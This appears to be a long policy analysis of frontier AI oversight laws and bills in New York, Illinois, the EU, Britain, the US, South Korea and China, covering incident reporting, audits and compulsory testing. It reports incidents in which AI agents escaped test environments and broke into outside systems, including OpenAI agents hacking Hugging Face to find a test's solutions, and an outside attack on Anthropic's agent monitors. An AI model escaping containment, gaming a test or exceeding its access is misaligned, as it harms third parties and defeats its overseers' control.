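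Developers report to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. They must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has happened, and the same 24-hour rule applies to imminent danger. They must also send summaries about internal use every quarter, unless the office agrees to a different schedule.

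A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts. It must renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The requirement resembles a licence in form, but filing does not depend on how dangerous the model is, and the office has no stated power to reject a company because of its test results.

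The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, plus $1,000 a day for failing to file the disclosure statement. Like California, New York has given itself no right to test models, but the office can add reporting requirements by regulation. It could probably use that power to ask companies for the token budgets and number of attempts used in their tests.

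### Illinois and its audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require large developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year. Its coverage, incident-reporting deadlines and penalties largely match those in New York's law. Reports go to the state's emergency management agency, and incident reports also go to the attorney general.

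The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to write a safety framework and undergo audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From then on, the Act requires a large developer to hire an auditor with expertise in frontier model safety. The developer and auditor must have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings.

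The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially followed its framework and met the law's requirements on publication and internal-use reports. The auditor must also describe any material departures and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but it can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies.

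Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification. That is true of the company's conduct, since an auditor could discover that a company skipped a promised test or published a result that conflicts with its own records. But the law does not mention running new tests on the model. An auditor might argue that access to the model is reasonably necessary, and a developer might reply that the audit concerns compliance rather than capability.

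The state also sees less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the same copy to the agency and the attorney general. Both offices can ask to see the report, but the developer may still redact it. Illinois officials will therefore depend on a redacted report from an auditor whom the company chose and paid.

Lawyers disagree about how well the three state laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine describes them as "substantially harmonized" and, in effect, a national standard, because leading developers operate in all three states. Levi and colleagues see an "emerging patchwork". Davis Wright Tremaine has the better case on capability reporting, because a developer can use much the same framework and model report in each state. The laws differ mostly in deadlines, fees and the Illinois audit.

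### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Operators of AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold the government set alongside other criteria, must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor for safety incidents and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act itself sets no deadline for reporting individual incidents. Officials can demand records and inspect a company's offices if they suspect a violation, but the Act does not expressly let them test a model. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, for offences such as ignoring an order to correct a violation. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

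China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply based on what a service does rather than how much computing went into it. A company that offers the Chinese public a service able to influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. General cybersecurity rules give most network operators four hours to report a serious incident. In practice, regulators test the model themselves before it goes public, and the authorities can suspend a service that breaks the rules. The tests concentrate on whether the model produces politically forbidden or otherwise illegal content, so they reveal little about its hacking or biological abilities. Models used only within a company are exempt.

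### The duties side by side

| Regime | Who is covered | What they report, and to whom | Deadline for incidents | Maximum penalty | May the government test the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proposed rule, 2024 (abandoned) | Anyone planning training above 10^26 operations, or with a very large cluster | Plans, security and test results, to Commerce each quarter | None | $10,000 or a year in prison, under the Defense Production Act | No |
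| EU AI Act | Providers of models presumed or found to pose systemic risk, usually above 10^25 operations | Notice within two weeks, risk information and incidents, to the AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Framework and model reports to the public; internal-use summaries and incidents to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1 million per violation | No |
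| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California | As in California, plus ownership details, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | As in California | As in New York, plus a redacted annual audit from 2028, to the emergency agency and attorney general | 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
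| South Korea | Systems above 10^26 operations that meet further criteria | Risk management results, to the science ministry | None in the Act | 30 million won | Not expressly |
| China | Public services able to influence opinion | Security assessment and registration, to the internet regulator | Usually 4 hours, under general cybersecurity rules | Suspension of the service | Yes, mainly for content |

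### What the laws have produced so far

The American laws mostly produce paperwork, much of which would probably exist without them. The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. A company can also meet its duty to report on a new model by including the required facts in its system card, the safety document that leading developers already publish with each release. The main change for these companies under SB 53 is that they can now be fined for ignoring their own frameworks or misleading the public about catastrophic risk.

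Compulsory transparency still has some value. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls it "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A legal requirement also prevents a company from quietly dropping its safety documents when a competitor does without them. But making a system card compulsory does not make a low score in it easier to interpret.

The quarterly summaries on internal use are newer. Both they and individual incident reports are confidential, so nobody outside the state government can judge them. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish its first annual report on incidents by January 2027, using anonymous and combined figures. New York's first is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Because an incident is defined narrowly, those reports could show a low total even if there were many escapes and break-ins that hurt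 nobody.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, defends the law as a way to gather evidence before deciding on stricter rules. It describes the law's approach as trusting companies to manage risk while enabling government bodies to verify their claims. The verification part is much less developed. Officials receive reports and can seek penalties, but SB 53 gives them no laboratory for testing models and no right to test a company's model. The report itself concludes that California needs to become better able to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

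Compelled access is much rarer. China routinely requires it, but mainly to control content. The EU has the power to compel access, but in August it requested information rather than access to a model. Western developers agreed to some of the most revealing outside tests of their systems. For example, Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, a researcher at METR, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. SB 53 would not have given Californian officials the right to run such a test.

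Article 92 could give European testers that kind of access even if a developer objected, but only on two grounds. The Commission can evaluate a model when the information it has obtained is not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or when it is investigating a systemic risk, especially after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. Those grounds suit an investigator with a particular suspicion, but a body that wants to run the same tests on every new model, as AISI does to measure trends, would have to justify each evaluation on one of them or keep relying on developers' consent.

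## The arguments for compulsion and for voluntary cooperation

Western developers have let AISI and CAISI test their models although no law requires it, and they could stop at any time. This worries people who favour compulsion, but those who favour cooperation fear that a legal duty would get governments less access than they have now.

### The case for a legal duty

The argument for compulsion is that developers learn about dangerous abilities before anyone else does, and each has reasons to keep quiet if its rivals might do the same. A developer that volunteers information this year can stop next year. Governments need time to prepare for a new ability, so finding out late leaves them less prepared.

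Two of the fullest statements of this reasoning do not call for compulsion. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments measure AI continuously, much as they track inflation, because calling in experts whenever a question came up was too slow. They predicted that without this monitoring, new products would surprise policymakers and hurried, badly informed laws would follow. In a footnote, they said that governments should study what an ordinary customer could buy, and that they were not asking for privileged access to companies' intellectual property. That limit would have kept a government from testing Mythos 5.1, which was not on general sale.

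*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes what a developer might report: its training runs, safety test results, safeguards, and near misses, meaning incidents that could have caused harm but did not. Other developers and independent experts would see the information about risks, but only governments would see the commercially sensitive details. Kolt and several co-authors did this work at Google DeepMind. The paper sets out a voluntary route and a regulatory one without insisting on either.

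Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to require developers to report capabilities, incidents and stocks of AI chips. He suggests that governments might also station inspectors at AI companies, as the American nuclear regulator does at power plants. His reason is mostly about timing. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which a government can find, but running the finished model takes only a few. Once a dangerous model exists, its owner may be unable to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone. If he is right, the most valuable report is one that arrives before training ends, as the Biden administration's abandoned rule would have required, because a test just before release would come too late.

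### Who finds out first

Until recently, governments heard about a new frontier model when its developer announced it or chose to tell them beforehand (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). Only the developer can run an unreleased model without permission, so the developer will usually be the first to know what the model can do.

A developer may not be the first to know what its model has done. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents got into other people's computer systems. The dates below come from eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), Anadolu Agency's July report on Anthropic, OpenAI's August technical report on the Hugging Face attack, and the Australian government's disclosure. "By" means that the developer or government knew no later than that date and may have known earlier.

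| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When a government knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests | From April | By 30 July | By 30 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI agent breaks into an Australian health-data portal | June | By 23 September | By 23 September | 23 September |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 21 July | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
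| Anthropic and OpenAI models act against outsiders during AISI's tests | 25–28 July | By 6 August | 28 July | By 6 August |
| Meta model exploits an outside service during a test | By 6 August | By 6 August | By 6 August | 6 August |

Developers are not always the first to know about a problem with their models. Hugging Face told the public about the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI then disclosed its role within a day. AISI, a government body, noticed the problem in its tests because it was running the models itself.

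The other rows give more support to the case for a legal duty to report. At least 12 weeks passed between the Australian break-in and its disclosure, and about three months or more between the first Anthropic breach and Anthropic's announcement. The companies may have kept quiet or may not have noticed. An incident-reporting law would make it easier to tell which, because its deadline runs from discovery and the company would have to record when that was.

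### What each kind of report would have caught

A capability report describes what a model can do, and would probably not have prevented any of these incidents. By May 2026 AISI had already published results showing that two models could carry out a long simulated attack on a company network, so anyone who read them knew that such a model might be able to break into a real network.

These were mostly containment failures. According to eWeek, OpenAI's models were taking a hacking test when they found an unknown flaw in the test's infrastructure, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's solutions. A configuration error at Irregular, a security firm, let the Meta model reach the internet. Anthropic's breaches also involved badly configured tests. A company does not list such errors in a capability report because it does not yet know about them. A report on safeguards,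 which Kolt and colleagues include in their scheme, might have led someone to ask how well the test environments were isolated.

Compulsory government testing would not have solved the problem either, given what happened in AISI's own tests. More testing with live internet access could have led to more incidents.

Incident reporting could cover all five cases, but only if the duty were broad enough. California's narrow definition would probably exclude most of them. It also matters who has to report. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, complained that a duty Britain is considering might fall only on the operators of essential services, which are the likely victims. An operator such as a hospital cannot report an intruder it has not noticed. A duty on American developers to report to the American government would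 not necessarily have helped Australia.

The purpose of capability reports is to warn a government about what criminals and hostile states will soon be able to do with similar models, so it is a mistake to judge the reports by whether they would have stopped a laboratory accident.

### Why a developer might keep quiet

Kolt and colleagues list four reasons for a developer to avoid reporting. Competitors might learn its secrets, bad news might damage its reputation, the report might help someone sue it, and its competitors might not report.

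A simple game shows how the last reason adds to the others. Suppose a developer loses 2 units by filing a report, through lost customers and legal exposure, and its rival gains 3 units from reading it, because the rival learns about a danger in time to avoid it. The table gives the result for developers A and B.

| | B reports | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −2, B gets 3 |
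| **A stays silent** | A gets 3, B gets −2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B reports, A gets 1 by reporting and 3 by staying silent. If B stays silent, A gets −2 by reporting and 0 by staying silent. A gets 2 more by staying silent in either case, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore stay silent and get 0, although each would get 1 if both reported.

A legal duty changes this if the expected penalty for silence is more than 2 units. If a silent developer has an even chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed 4 units. Real penalties may be too small. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to it.

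Kolt and colleagues suggest sharing risk information only with developers that contribute some of their own, which would also change the game without a law. A developer that stays silent then gets 0 whatever its rival does. With these numbers, A does better by reporting if it thinks the chance that B will report is above two in three. The problem is then whether the developers trust each other to report, which a public promise might solve. Kolt and colleagues also propose that developers pay a deposit and get it back in instalments for as long as they take part in good faith.

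Only the original game needs a penalty to get developers to report, so it matters which version is closer to the truth. A little evidence supports the version that depends on trust. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, Anthropic disclosed its breaches nine days later, and Meta followed a week after that. Perhaps Anthropic and Meta found it easier to disclose once a rival had. But three disclosures are not many, and OpenAI spoke only after its victim had made the attack public. A confidential report to a government is also less damaging to a company than a public one, which may help explain why developers have cooperated with AISI.

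Kolt and colleagues warn that a company required to report its safety test results may run fewer or gentler tests. They suggest protecting companies from legal liability arising from their reports. A law can also require the tests themselves, as the EU's AI Act does, but a company could still comply with weak tests.

### What late or interrupted information costs

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI's early access was interrupted for 17 days after the White House's September request, and concluded that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, had already said on 8 July that the United States had delayed Britain's access to some advanced models in the preceding weeks.

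These events show that voluntary access is fragile, but they are weak evidence for a British law because the pressure came from the companies' own government. A British statute would have left OpenAI and Anthropic with conflicting demands from the two governments, and they have much more to lose by defying the American one. An American law giving CAISI a right to test models would not have helped AISI either. The argument that volunteers can withdraw is strongest for the United States, which has legal authority over the companies and could require them to give its own testers access.

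How much a late report matters depends on how long others take to catch up. If open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, as AISI found, a government that learns of an ability on release day has about that long before anyone can download a model with a similar ability. If the developer had used the model internally for two months before release and reported the ability at the start, the government would have had six to nine months.

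A government that gets early notice could use the extra time to good effect. British pilot schemes have already used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems, ITPro reported. The need is also growing. Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. But early notice helps only if the government has enough skilled people to act on it, and requiring developers to report does not provide those people.

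### The case for cooperation

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended the British approach to MPs on 8 July, in a hearing recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He said Britain had access to models "as a result of capability, not statute". In his account, companies submit models because AISI's testers are good enough to be useful. He said that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States had used a law to get models before release. He also said Britain was the only country besides the United States that could test unreleased closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

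Narayan's claim about the law leaves out China's content tests. His claim is stronger if he means tests for dangerous abilities, because the EU could not yet enforce its power to demand access when he spoke.

Charlie Maynard, a member of the committee, questioned how good Britain's access was. He said that AISI had been unable to verify the effectiveness of GPT-5.5's final configuration, and that a compressed testing period had produced only interim results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models and offered the committee more detail. He also called Britain's access "very tenuous", which is close to what critics of the voluntary system argue.

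A voluntary agreement can give evaluators fuller access than a law. A law has to specify what a company must provide, and a reluctant company can provide only that. A willing company can lend its engineers, share a version of the model without safeguards and explain odd results. Agreements are also quicker to change, which matters when important tests become too easy for models within months. Staff may also speak more freely to a scientist who wants to understand a fault than to an official who might punish the company for it.

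The argument from trust would be stronger if reporting laws had made developers less willing to cooperate, but there is no sign of that so far. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements with CAISI four months after California's law took effect. But that law requires only documents, so the agreements are weak evidence of how developers would react to compulsory testing.

One way to protect trust is to separate testing from enforcement. In November, a Commons committee proposed that AISI supply technical evidence and a separate regulator have the power to enforce the rules, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Developers might still be guarded with AISI if they expected the regulator to see everything AISI learned, so trust would depend largely on what information the two bodies could share.

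Companies may also resist a light duty because they expect a heavier one to follow. Belfield sets out a path in which companies would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit a risk assessment, and might eventually need approval. He ties each stage to rising risk, but a developer that objects to needing approval has a reason to oppose the notification requirement too.

Britain's hardest problem is its lack of leverage over developers. Narayan told MPs that none of the leading companies was incorporated in Britain or trained its models there. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American. Britain could make testing a condition of selling to British customers, as the EU does with its own rules, but its market is much smaller. If a company responded by launching late in Britain or not at all, British users would lose the product while attackers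 abroad could still use the model against British targets. "We cannot stop those models," Narayan said, adding that Britain could not stop capable Chinese ones either. He concluded that the country should put more effort into withstanding attacks.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri also think Britain should rely less on early access, but they want AISI to build other strengths, such as helping British firms that check AI systems become trusted suppliers. That would make the institute more useful if it lost its access again, though ministers would not learn from it what an unreleased model can do.

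### Who holds which position

| Who | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Kanishka Narayan, UK AI minister | Prefers agreements but does not rule out a law; is studying incident reporting |
| Andy Burnham, UK prime minister | Wants an international agreement on disclosure and independent checks; asks companies to cooperate meanwhile |
| Commons business committee | Wants a law with access to models, incident reporting and a new regulator |
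| White House | Relies on voluntary testing and commitments; Trump rejects guardrails |
| Anthropic | Has proposed principles for legislation, including testing and audits |
| OpenAI | Wants mandatory national safety rules |
| Google DeepMind | Its chair wants a global testing framework led by the United States |
| Meta | Signed the White House accord but refused to sign the EU's code of practice |

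Narayan has moved towards legislation, but only in his statements. In August he told Reuters that he would consider compulsory testing if it became a better way to protect the public, according to ITPro's *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*. In an October speech he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He also told developers not to release a system if they could not control the risks, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026). No British law lets him enforce that instruction. Polo noted that the October plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

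Burnham's proposals are broader but would take longer. He wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI at a summit in November 2027. 10 Downing Street said AISI would publish standards for discussion before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

Parliament is less patient, and the Business and Trade Committee wants a bill in the next session that makes it compulsory to report near misses as well as incidents. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, published in September, called for a broader law and a single AI regulator. MPs have also had some trouble getting information. In a September letter to AISI's director, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

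In the United States, the companies have gone further than the president. Reuters reported on 9 September that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development of AI capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI all agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Their agreement to slow down does not commit them to a duty to report. Amodei came closer to supporting one in November, when he set out principles for legislation that included risk assessments, testing, audits and independent evaluators. The Associated Press reported that on 30 November he also announced a six-week delay to the next stage of work on Anthropic's latest model, which shows that a company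 can act cautiously without a law.

Trump found the executives' appeals suspicious. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". The executives may be hoping for rules that hurt smaller competitors more than their own companies. A less cynical explanation, based on the payoff table, is that a company that would lose customers by reporting alone can still gain from a law that makes its rivals report too.

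## Bills and proposals for compulsory testing, and what would follow from a result

Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would make developers submit frontier models to outside scrutiny, but Congress has passed none of them. OpenAI and Anthropic have also described the kind of law they would accept. The proposals mostly cover the same dangers, chiefly cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that escape human control. They differ in who would examine a model and who could act on a bad result.

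### Government tests before release

The American AI Security Act would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it, and again before releasing a substantially modified version, according to MeriTalk. Developers would also have to share information about the model's training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would test the model for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make a chemical, biological or radiological weapon. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, introduced the bill on 10 November 2026 with Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York.

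The NSA would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, published when Gottheimer announced the bill in September. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, unless the NSA missed its deadline. That exception protects companies from a slow agency, but an overworked NSA could let a dangerous model through by running out of time.

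Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He has a good point about clearances, because some of the most sensitive questions about weapons are classified. But the NSA specialises in codes and computer networks, so it would probably need help from other agencies to judge a model's knowledge of biology.

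A 2025 Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal would give the government much deeper access. It would make testing compulsory at the Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. They could release their systems only if they complied with the testing programme, which seems to mean taking part rather than achieving a particular score.

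OpenAI proposed a milder version on 2 June 2026 in its framework "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI". CAISI would have to test each frontier model before release but could not block the release, and a developer could go ahead with it if CAISI had not finished in time. In a commentary of the same name for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Khan (2026) pointed out that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up.

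Khan worries more about timing, because OpenAI's plan would replace state safety laws with a federal law that depends on tests, definitions and qualified auditors that do not exist yet. If Congress cancelled the state laws first, developers could spend years under no working rules. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state laws in force until the federal tests were running. Khan also doubts that the country needs a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier companies and the government might assess them faster and more independently.

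### Licensed verifiers and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would require each of the largest developers to hire a private, independent verifier. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that the requirement would apply to roughly five companies.

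The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the verifier see unredacted records, interview staff and examine the company's systems. The verifier would report at least every six months, and the Under Secretary would receive each report at the same time as the company. Officials would therefore know more than they will under the Illinois law, which gives them only a redacted audit.

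An Illinois auditor checks whether a company has followed its own safety policy, whereas a FRONTIER verifier would also have to judge whether the policy was good enough. Under the bill, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, but nobody knows how to calculate either. Two competent verifiers could therefore disagree about the same model, and a developer would have a reason to hire the more lenient one.

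The bill has some protection against this. The Commerce Department would write rules on conflicts of interest, and it would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. Verifiers that had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate remedy could keep their licences. Almost nobody could sue a verifier over a catastrophe, however, so the main deterrent would be the threat of losing the licence.

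The FRONTIER Act gives no government laboratory an express right to run a developer's model. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment, for example after an incident, but a verifier would carry it out. The bill's incident reporting is broader than California's, because the theft of model weights or a loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. A developer whose agents broke out of a test and into another company's systems would probably have to report it within 72 hours.

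The bill's strongest provision is an emergency power that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use on finding that it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California's law does, with the same thresholds, and defines imminent as "present or impending". Anyone who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

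Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced it on the same day in July. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that companies would also have to build the technical means to shut down or slow their models. Without those means, a company could not quickly obey an order to suspend a model.

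All these bills have little time left, because the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and any bill that has not passed by then has to start again. In September, Obernolte hoped that the FRONTIER Act would get a hearing in November and that the House might vote in December on a package including it, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By mid-November, Gottheimer was already discussing what the next Congress might pass.

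### Anthropic's draft bill

In June, Anthropic took a tougher public position than OpenAI, publishing a framework under which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft. On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had shared privately with congressional offices. A spokesperson told Reuters that the draft represented the June framework's proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

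The draft would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and have independent evaluators examine them. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it to the department within 72 hours.

To stop the model, the department would have to go to a federal judge in Washington, show that the risk was imminent and explain why a milder measure would not be enough, according to Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026). The judge could halt internal use as well as a public release. The draft has the same thresholds as the FRONTIER Act, 50 people and $1 billion.

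Journalist Shakeel Hashim wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. That depends on which powers the draft would leave in place. CNA reported that the draft would forbid any other federal department, agency or officer to suspend a model. But Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the new court procedure would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. Exame also reported that the draft preserves powers under other laws. If Cimino is right, the government could still do what it did to Anthropic in June.

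Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the draft would let companies write and loosen their own safety standards, but welcomed the access it would give evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Cimino responded on 18 October that Anthropic would rewrite the part that overrides state laws, reconsider the thresholds and look for ways to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient evaluator. He added that the bar for blocking a model could not be so high that the government never used the power. Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes the statement. On 5 November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the text as an early, private draft. Dario Amodei's November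 principles for legislation covered testing and audits, but Anthropic has published no revised bill.

### Britain's lapsed plans and the committee's report

Britain's Labour government came to power in 2024 on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said he would legislate within a year to make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding. Ministers delayed the bill in 2025, when they were also trying to stay close to the new Trump administration, and have not introduced one since.

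The Commons business committee tried to revive the idea on 18 November 2026 with its report *Guardrails for Growth*. The report listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of legal powers to access models and to stop an unsafe release. According to the Society for Computers & Law's summary of the evidence, developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but each company sets its own safety threshold and judges for itself whether it has met it.

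The committee's proposed regulator would be separate from AISI. It could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service if its developer could not control the risks. Ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept.

A material change in a model's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. That would help with models that improve between tests, as Claude Mythos Preview did. Controls on training would be much harder to apply, because a British regulator could not pause a training run in Texas.

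### One worrying result under each design

In a hypothetical case, an American developer plans to release a model on 1 March 2027. On 1 February, testers find that with its safeguards off, the model can take over a well-defended simulated company network in eight of ten attempts. An expert needs six hours to get past the safeguards. The developer's engineers already use the model every day.

The table assumes that each proposal is already law and covers the model, and that the American government tester, where there is one, received the model on 1 February.

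| Design | Who examines the model | Could the developer release it on 1 March? | Could its engineers keep using it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary system of 2026 | CAISI or other agencies, by agreement | Yes, unless officials use another power, such as export controls | Yes, with the same exception |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Only if the review is finished and the developer has followed the recommendations | Apparently yes |
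| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | Apparently yes, if it has complied with the programme | Apparently yes |
| OpenAI's framework | CAISI | Yes | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verifier | Yes, unless the Secretary of Commerce issues an order | Yes, with the same exception |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluator | Yes, unless a judge stops it | Yes, with the same exception |
| Commons committee's plan | Independent evaluators, with evidence from AISI | Not in Britain, if the regulator objects | Yes, if they work outside Britain |

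Under Gottheimer's bill the NSA would have until 3 March, or until 2 April with the extension. It might recommend better filters and an early release to the people who defend important networks. A cooperative developer would lose a few weeks. If the NSA had not finished by 2 April, the developer could release the model without fixing anything, despite the worrying test result.

OpenAI's framework would leave the decision to the developer, which would have to add suitable safeguards and explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. The main sanction would come afterwards, as liability for severe harm. Khan calls this the hardest part of the plan to pin down, since OpenAI stated it as a principle without proposing a legal standard.

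Under the FRONTIER Act, what follows a verifier's finding would depend on whether the risk was imminent. If the verifier had earlier approved the developer's precautions and now considered them too weak, but did not think a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to tell the developer and the Under Secretary within seven days. The developer would have seven days to reply, and the verifier seven more to judge the reply. The bill itself does not oblige the developer to make the recommended changes, although the Commerce Department could write rules on when it must. Without such rules, the developer could release the model despite the verifier's objections.

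If the verifier considered the risk imminent, it would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Suppose the Secretary then served a provisional order on 5 February. That order could last 45 days and be followed by a final order lasting 90, so the Secretary could keep the model off the market until 20 June without making a fresh finding. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days and would get a decision within 30 days of asking. It could not ordinarily go to court until the Secretary issued the final order.

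Eight successes out of ten would not settle whether the risk was imminent, because that depends on facts the test did not measure. The Secretary would have to argue that somebody was likely to get hold of the model, defeat its safeguards and cause harm on the scale in the definition. The developer could answer that it monitors its users and that six hours of expert work would deter most criminals.

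Anthropic's draft would put the same argument before a judge, but the model could stay in use until the judge ruled. The developer could also propose a milder remedy, and the Commerce Department would have to explain why that was not enough. Limiting this model to approved customers, for example, might well be enough.

Zvi argues that the government should be able to take down a dangerous model first and argue about it later, because some mistakes with AI are irreversible. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this. His argument is strongest when the developer is about to publish the weights, since no later order could recall every copy. It is weaker for a model that runs only on the developer's computers, because a court could order the developer to switch it off, though that would not undo any damage already done.

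### Licensing and political favour

Opponents of compulsory testing fear that it will turn into licensing, and that officials will use the licences to reward friends and punish critics. Gottheimer's bill comes fairly close to licensing, since release generally depends on satisfying the NSA. He says it "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation", and the rule on missed deadlines partly supports him. But the NSA could still favour one company by finishing its tests in a week and taking the full 60 days for a rival.

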